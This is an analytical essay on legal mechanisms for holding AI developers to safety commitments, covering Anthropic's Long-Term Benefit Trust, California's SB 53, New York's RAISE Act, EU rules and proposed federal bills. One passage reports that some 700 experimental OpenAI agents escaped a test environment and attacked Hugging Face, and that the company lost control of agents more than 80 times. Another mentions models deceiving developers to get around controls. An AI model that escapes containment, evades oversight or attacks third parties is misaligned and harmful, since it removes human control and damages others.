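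An AI safety charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares to gain the right to sue. Shareholders usually bring such cases on the company's behalf, which normally requires them to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so the charity would need to buy in advance. It would then have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have approved that decision. No court appears to have found that a Delaware company's directors failed to balance these interests properly.

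Public benefit corporation status therefore does more to protect directors who want to put safety first than to restrain those who don't. A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada until 2024, when it dropped the status without announcing the change. In Delaware, the board must propose such a change and the holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the company's charter requires more.

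### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. The Trust's special Class T stock lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect the remaining three. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a 50.1% majority of the votes for those three seats through a company of their own, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

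The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the company's executives. This could work over months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next week. The Trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

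The Trust keeps its majority on Anthropic's board only if the trustees fill their seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the directors they elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left the board with three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The Trust can also be changed without the trustees' agreement. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust or its powers. The structure it adopted for the share sale gives the founders more influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters.

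The founders' voting power begins to expire when no more than two of them or their successors remain. The Trust would then matter more, although Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The Trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health.

No outsider seems able to enforce the Trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The lawyers who helped design the Trust described it in 2023 as a "purpose trust", which exists to serve a goal instead of named beneficiaries. They wrote that Anthropic could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough of the company's stock for long enough. But the Trust is supposed to restrain the company and resist pressure from its investors, so both seem ill-suited to enforcing it if the trustees become too compliant. The Trust apparently isn't a charity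 either, so attorneys general probably don't supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust chooses four directors; shareholders, led by the founders, choose three |
| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Management or the board |
| Shares needed to sue over the balance of interests | 2% of the company, or about $16 billion worth | $2 million worth |
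| Role of attorneys general | They supervise the Foundation and have specific safety commitments from OpenAI | No comparable role |

Anthropic's shareholders can sue more easily than OpenAI's, but public officials oversee OpenAI. Neither company gives a hospital the right to sue if criminals attack it using the company's model.

### Can a company bind itself to a purpose?

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita thinks these structures show how hard it is for well-meaning founders to commit a company to a social purpose. He was writing about an earlier suit, in which Musk relied on a supposed "founding agreement" with OpenAI. Tallarita doubts the agreement was a real contract. Even if it was, OpenAI had promised to develop advanced AI for the public benefit only "when applicable", and its board would decide when the promise applied.

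A more careful donor could write a contract that prohibits the charity from selling its technology to for-profit companies or paying executives in stock options. But Tallarita argues that no contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive, when to fire her, or how to balance safety against revenue in unforeseen situations. A company with too many fixed rules also couldn't compete. The board must therefore keep substantial discretion, and the outcome depends on who sits on it.

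In his view, protecting the board from investors doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to make sure the board stays loyal to the mission. Such protection may not even be possible. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after investors pressed for it and most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had complete control in theory, but using that control might have destroyed the company.

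Tallarita would instead give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to do so. He considers attorneys general "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. He also wants AI companies to disclose as much as publicly listed companies do about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts.

Anthropic's listing has partly met these conditions. The company now has to publish much of the information he asked for, and many investors own enough shares to sue, but they still have little incentive to do so. If a lawsuit made a $1.5 trillion company give up $500 million in profit, an investor with $2 million in shares would bear only about $667 of the loss. That wouldn't deter her, but she would also gain almost nothing, because the benefit of any improvement in safety would be shared by everyone. Lawyers who bring shareholder suits usually take their fees from the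 money they recover, and a suit to make a company earn less doesn't recover any.

Attorneys general have done better with OpenAI than one would expect from Tallarita's argument. Musk's suit lasted almost two years and ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. OpenAI wanted the two states' cooperation to complete its restructuring, and their attorneys general used that leverage to keep the nonprofit in control and obtain commitments about future decisions without going to trial. Unlike a private plaintiff, who usually has to wait until a company has arguably broken the law, a regulator or a board can intervene before anyone gets hurt.

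Their success also depended on timing, because OpenAI needed something from the two states in 2025. It may not need anything from them when it next decides whether to release a risky model. Attorneys general have many other charities and companies to watch, and they rely on OpenAI for much of what they know about its technology. The safety committee has better information and can act within days, but its members have to be willing to confront management, and the public can't easily tell whether they are.

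Anthropic could partly achieve Tallarita's goal without new legislation. The law on purpose trusts generally lets a trust's creator name someone to enforce it. Anthropic could name an independent safety organisation, pay its legal costs and let it see the evidence behind the company's safety decisions. The organisation would have a reason to sue that ordinary investors lack. But it would be of little use if Anthropic's founders and employees could remove it when it became inconvenient.

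## Can legislation make developers' own safety commitments binding?

California's attorney general won safety commitments from OpenAI because the company needed the state's cooperation to restructure. A statute can also bind developers that don't need the state's cooperation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and a developer that breaks its rules risks a penalty.

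In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called the idea of making a company's own rules legally binding "enforced self-regulation". In their version, a company drafts rules to suit its business, a government agency approves them or sends them back, and the government punishes breaches. California left out the approval step, so each developer decides how much to promise.

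### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not cover a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

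The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself or one that steers a million shoppers towards worse deals.

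A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

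The developer must then "comply with" its framework. If it promises to test every model before release and skips a test, it has broken California law, regardless of its terms of service. Nobody has to show that a user read the framework, relied on it or gave anything in return for it.

A developer can still change its framework without permission. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change, and the justification can be that competitors are less careful. If it weakens the framework on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March, it has until 31 March to publish the change. A court might hold the developer to the old version in the meantime, but the statute doesn't settle this.

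SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban covers fewer subjects than the FTC's power over deception, but the state doesn't have to show that a statement was likely to affect what consumers bought.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum had been $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of late amendments. A developer that gained $400 million by breaking a pledge would keep $399 million after paying the maximum penalty for one violation.

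Employees have stronger rights. If staff who work on the risk of serious incidents report a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate colleague, the developer may not retaliate against them. An employee who loses her job can sue under what the law firm Steptoe describes as a private right of action, meaning a statutory right for the injured person to go to court. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees can often see breaches that the public can't, so protecting them may help enforcement more than the penalty does.

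### The first alleged breaches

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 yet. The best-known accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, it argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute is over what the wording of OpenAI's framework means. SB 53 allows a judge to overrule the company's interpretation, which nobody outside the company could do before, but only if the attorney general brings a case.

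The Midas Project's later accusations are more straightforward. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The company committed in the framework to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

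OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Relying on that framework is reasonable for cyberattacks, but the Midas Project says it includes no assessment of loss of control. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the penalties could reach $3 million.

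In July, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a testing environment and spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI,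 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The state's two main claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of 10,000 Californians who saw a misleading statement, they could owe $50 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, a remedy that SB 53 doesn't provide.

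SB 53 may also be poorly suited to the attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack on another company that injures nobody usually counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

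### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The final version was signed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final version closely follows California's SB 53 but adds requirements on matters such as who owns the developer.

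The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's most important addition is probably an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. This office might be able to make developers' frameworks more specific over time, whereas California's attorney general can only enforce the framework a developer has written.

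The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

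| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
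| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

The code is also a hybrid. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, then has to follow what it wrote. But the code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 doesn't mention one of these, harmful manipulation, so OpenAI probably took it from the European code. If so, a European rule about what a framework must contain led to a promise that California might now enforce.

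### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says of developers under SB 53 that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it can give as much or as little detail as it likes. If it promises, as xAI once did, not to release a model that lies in more than half of its answers on a named test, it breaks that promise by releasing a model that is over the limit by one percentage point. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards in light of test results" is almost impossible to break, so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording instead.

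Developers can also keep their legally binding commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary. Breaking that policy wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53, although making a misleading statement about the policy could.

There is little evidence so far that developers have cut their promises to the minimum. OpenAI committed to publish risk tiers that SB 53 didn't require, even though a vaguer document would have been legally safer. But the law has been in force for less than a year and nobody has paid a penalty. Developers may become more cautious after the first large penalty.

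A legislature can prevent empty frameworks by specifying some of their content itself. It could require tests for named dangers before every release, or a minimum period for outside experts to examine a model. But these rules can go out of date. Anthropic's models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge within a few years, and a law that had named those tests would now require developers to run them even though they are nearly useless.

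The EU partly addresses this by requiring providers to assess and reduce systemic risk even if their own frameworks promise very little, so a vague framework is a poor defence. Enforcing that requirement takes Commission staff who can judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, whereas California's attorney general can often show a breach of SB 53 just by comparing what a developer promised with what it did.

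Outside audits would make breaches easier to find. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially followed its own rules and sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. According to a California Assembly analysis, the delay until 2030 would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, so developers now only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

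Audits and minimum content depend on each other. An auditor who checks a company against a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" will almost always find that it complied. The size of the penalty matters too. If an audit raised the chance of catching a breach from 10% to 90%, the expected penalty under SB 53 would rise from $100,000 to $900,000. That might persuade a developer to publish a risk rating, which costs very little, but not to give up $400 million by delaying a model. A developer with worldwide turnover of $30 billion would face a maximum European fine of $900 million, which would outweigh the $400 million if the developer thought it had more than a 44% chance of paying it.

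### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code mainly protect the public from large-scale harm. None of them requires a developer to put its users' interests before its own. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require this of companies whose agents act on a user's behalf. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

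The bill's first aim is competition. It would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers to let people use outside agents on their sites, so a shopper could send her own agent to Amazon instead of using Amazon's (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*). Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, thinks truly independent agents could help users find the best deals and avoid manipulative designs.

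An outside agent is better for the shopper only if it is loyal to her, so the two parts of the bill belong together. Providers would owe users duties of loyalty and care and would face limits on how they use the data their agents collect. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's (2026) summary of the draft, these limits include restrictions on making money from the data. Providers would also have to register with the FTC and keep records of what their agents do. Those records could make disloyalty easier to prove.

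Independent bodies could certify that a provider meets the standards. According to Biometric Update, certification would create a presumption of compliance that the other side could rebut with evidence. Providers that breached their duties could lose their registration, which would threaten a company that sells only shopping agents far more than a $1 million penalty would. But the certifier would need to be independent of the companies that pay it, or the presumption would mostly protect disloyal providers.

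### The pension model

The Stanford researchers based their approach to AI agents on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the 1974 law that governs workplace pensions and health plans. An employer often runs the pension plan for its own staff, which creates a conflict of interest. Congress allowed this but required employers to be loyal to their staff only when performing certain functions, such as managing the plan's money.

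American courts therefore ask whether the company was acting as an employer or as a fiduciary. In *Lockheed v. Spink* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not act as a fiduciary when it changes the terms of a benefit plan. In *Varity v. Howe*, decided the same year, a company had persuaded employees to move to a failing subsidiary by misleading them about the security of their benefits. The Court held that the company was acting as a fiduciary when it misled them.

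Applied to AI, this approach would require a developer to act loyally toward a user when its agent chooses a hotel or spends the user's money. Retiring a model or raising the price would probably count as an ordinary business decision. The woman who talks to a model every evening would have no claim when it was retired, but she might have one if the company had sold her a longer subscription by assuring her that the model would last. Even that is uncertain, because the Stanford model covers only tasks a user has delegated.

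ERISA also bars contract terms from relieving a fiduciary of its duties, and it lets members of a plan sue to make a disloyal fiduciary restore the plan's losses and give up its profits. If Congress copied only ERISA's definition of a fiduciary, AI users would get neither protection.

ERISA also overrides most state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), two patients said they were harmed when their health plans refused to cover treatment their doctors recommended. The Supreme Court held that ERISA displaced their claims under Texas law, leaving them with much narrower federal remedies. An AI law modeled on ERISA could likewise give users a right to loyalty while removing state claims that are worth more to them.

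### Federal bills and state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier developers, but several bills would regulate them directly. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require government testing of the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would impose a similar requirement, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the testing. Under either bill, a developer would have to undergo testing even if its own safety framework didn't include it.

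Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates objected that the main bill already in Congress was stronger. The draft would also displace some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". A developer that supports regulation still has an interest in how strict it is, and the imminent-catastrophe standard would make it very difficult to stop a model early.

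Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had limited success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Either an agency has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or Congress has to pass a new law that overrides it.

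Such a federal law would override SB 53. California also lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has found at least substantially equivalent. This sensibly spares developers from reporting the same incident under several sets of rules. A federal law that replaced SB 53 with voluntary audits would be much worse for the public.

### Who would be able to sue

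Most of these laws and proposals leave enforcement to public officials.

| Law or proposal | Can users sue under it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, but employees can sue over retaliation |
| RAISE Act | No |
| EU AI Act | Not individually for damages, but consumer organisations may bring collective actions |
| AI AGENT Act | Apparently not; it relies on the FTC and deregistration |
| Stanford model | Only if Congress also copies ERISA's right to sue |
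| Secure AI Development Act and AI Risk Evaluation Act | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently not |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes |

The exception is the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley that would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It concerns harm from defective products, not broken promises or disloyalty.

Private plaintiffs may be able to use SB 53 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people challenge business practices that break other statutes, if they have lost money or property. They can ask for an injunction or their money back, but not damages. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a subscriber could argue that a developer's breach of its framework was an unlawful practice. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

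Four advocacy groups have already asked a San Francisco court for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, November 2026). They argue that the companies admit their systems could cause a catastrophe and have no reliable way to control them. Advocacy groups rarely lose money as customers do, but California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it had to divert resources to respond to the unlawful practice.

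SB 53 might help a hospital sue a developer whose model criminals used to attack it. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, the hospital could argue that the developer broke the statute by skipping a cybersecurity test promised in its framework. It would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack, which would be difficult.

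A full private right of action would put much more pressure on developers. If California let a million users each sue for $100 when a developer breached its framework, one breach could cost the developer $100 million, 100 times the current maximum penalty. The developer would have far more reason to keep its promises, but also to publish a framework too vague to break. Private suits therefore work better for duties that legislators write, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions, than for promises that developers choose for themselves.
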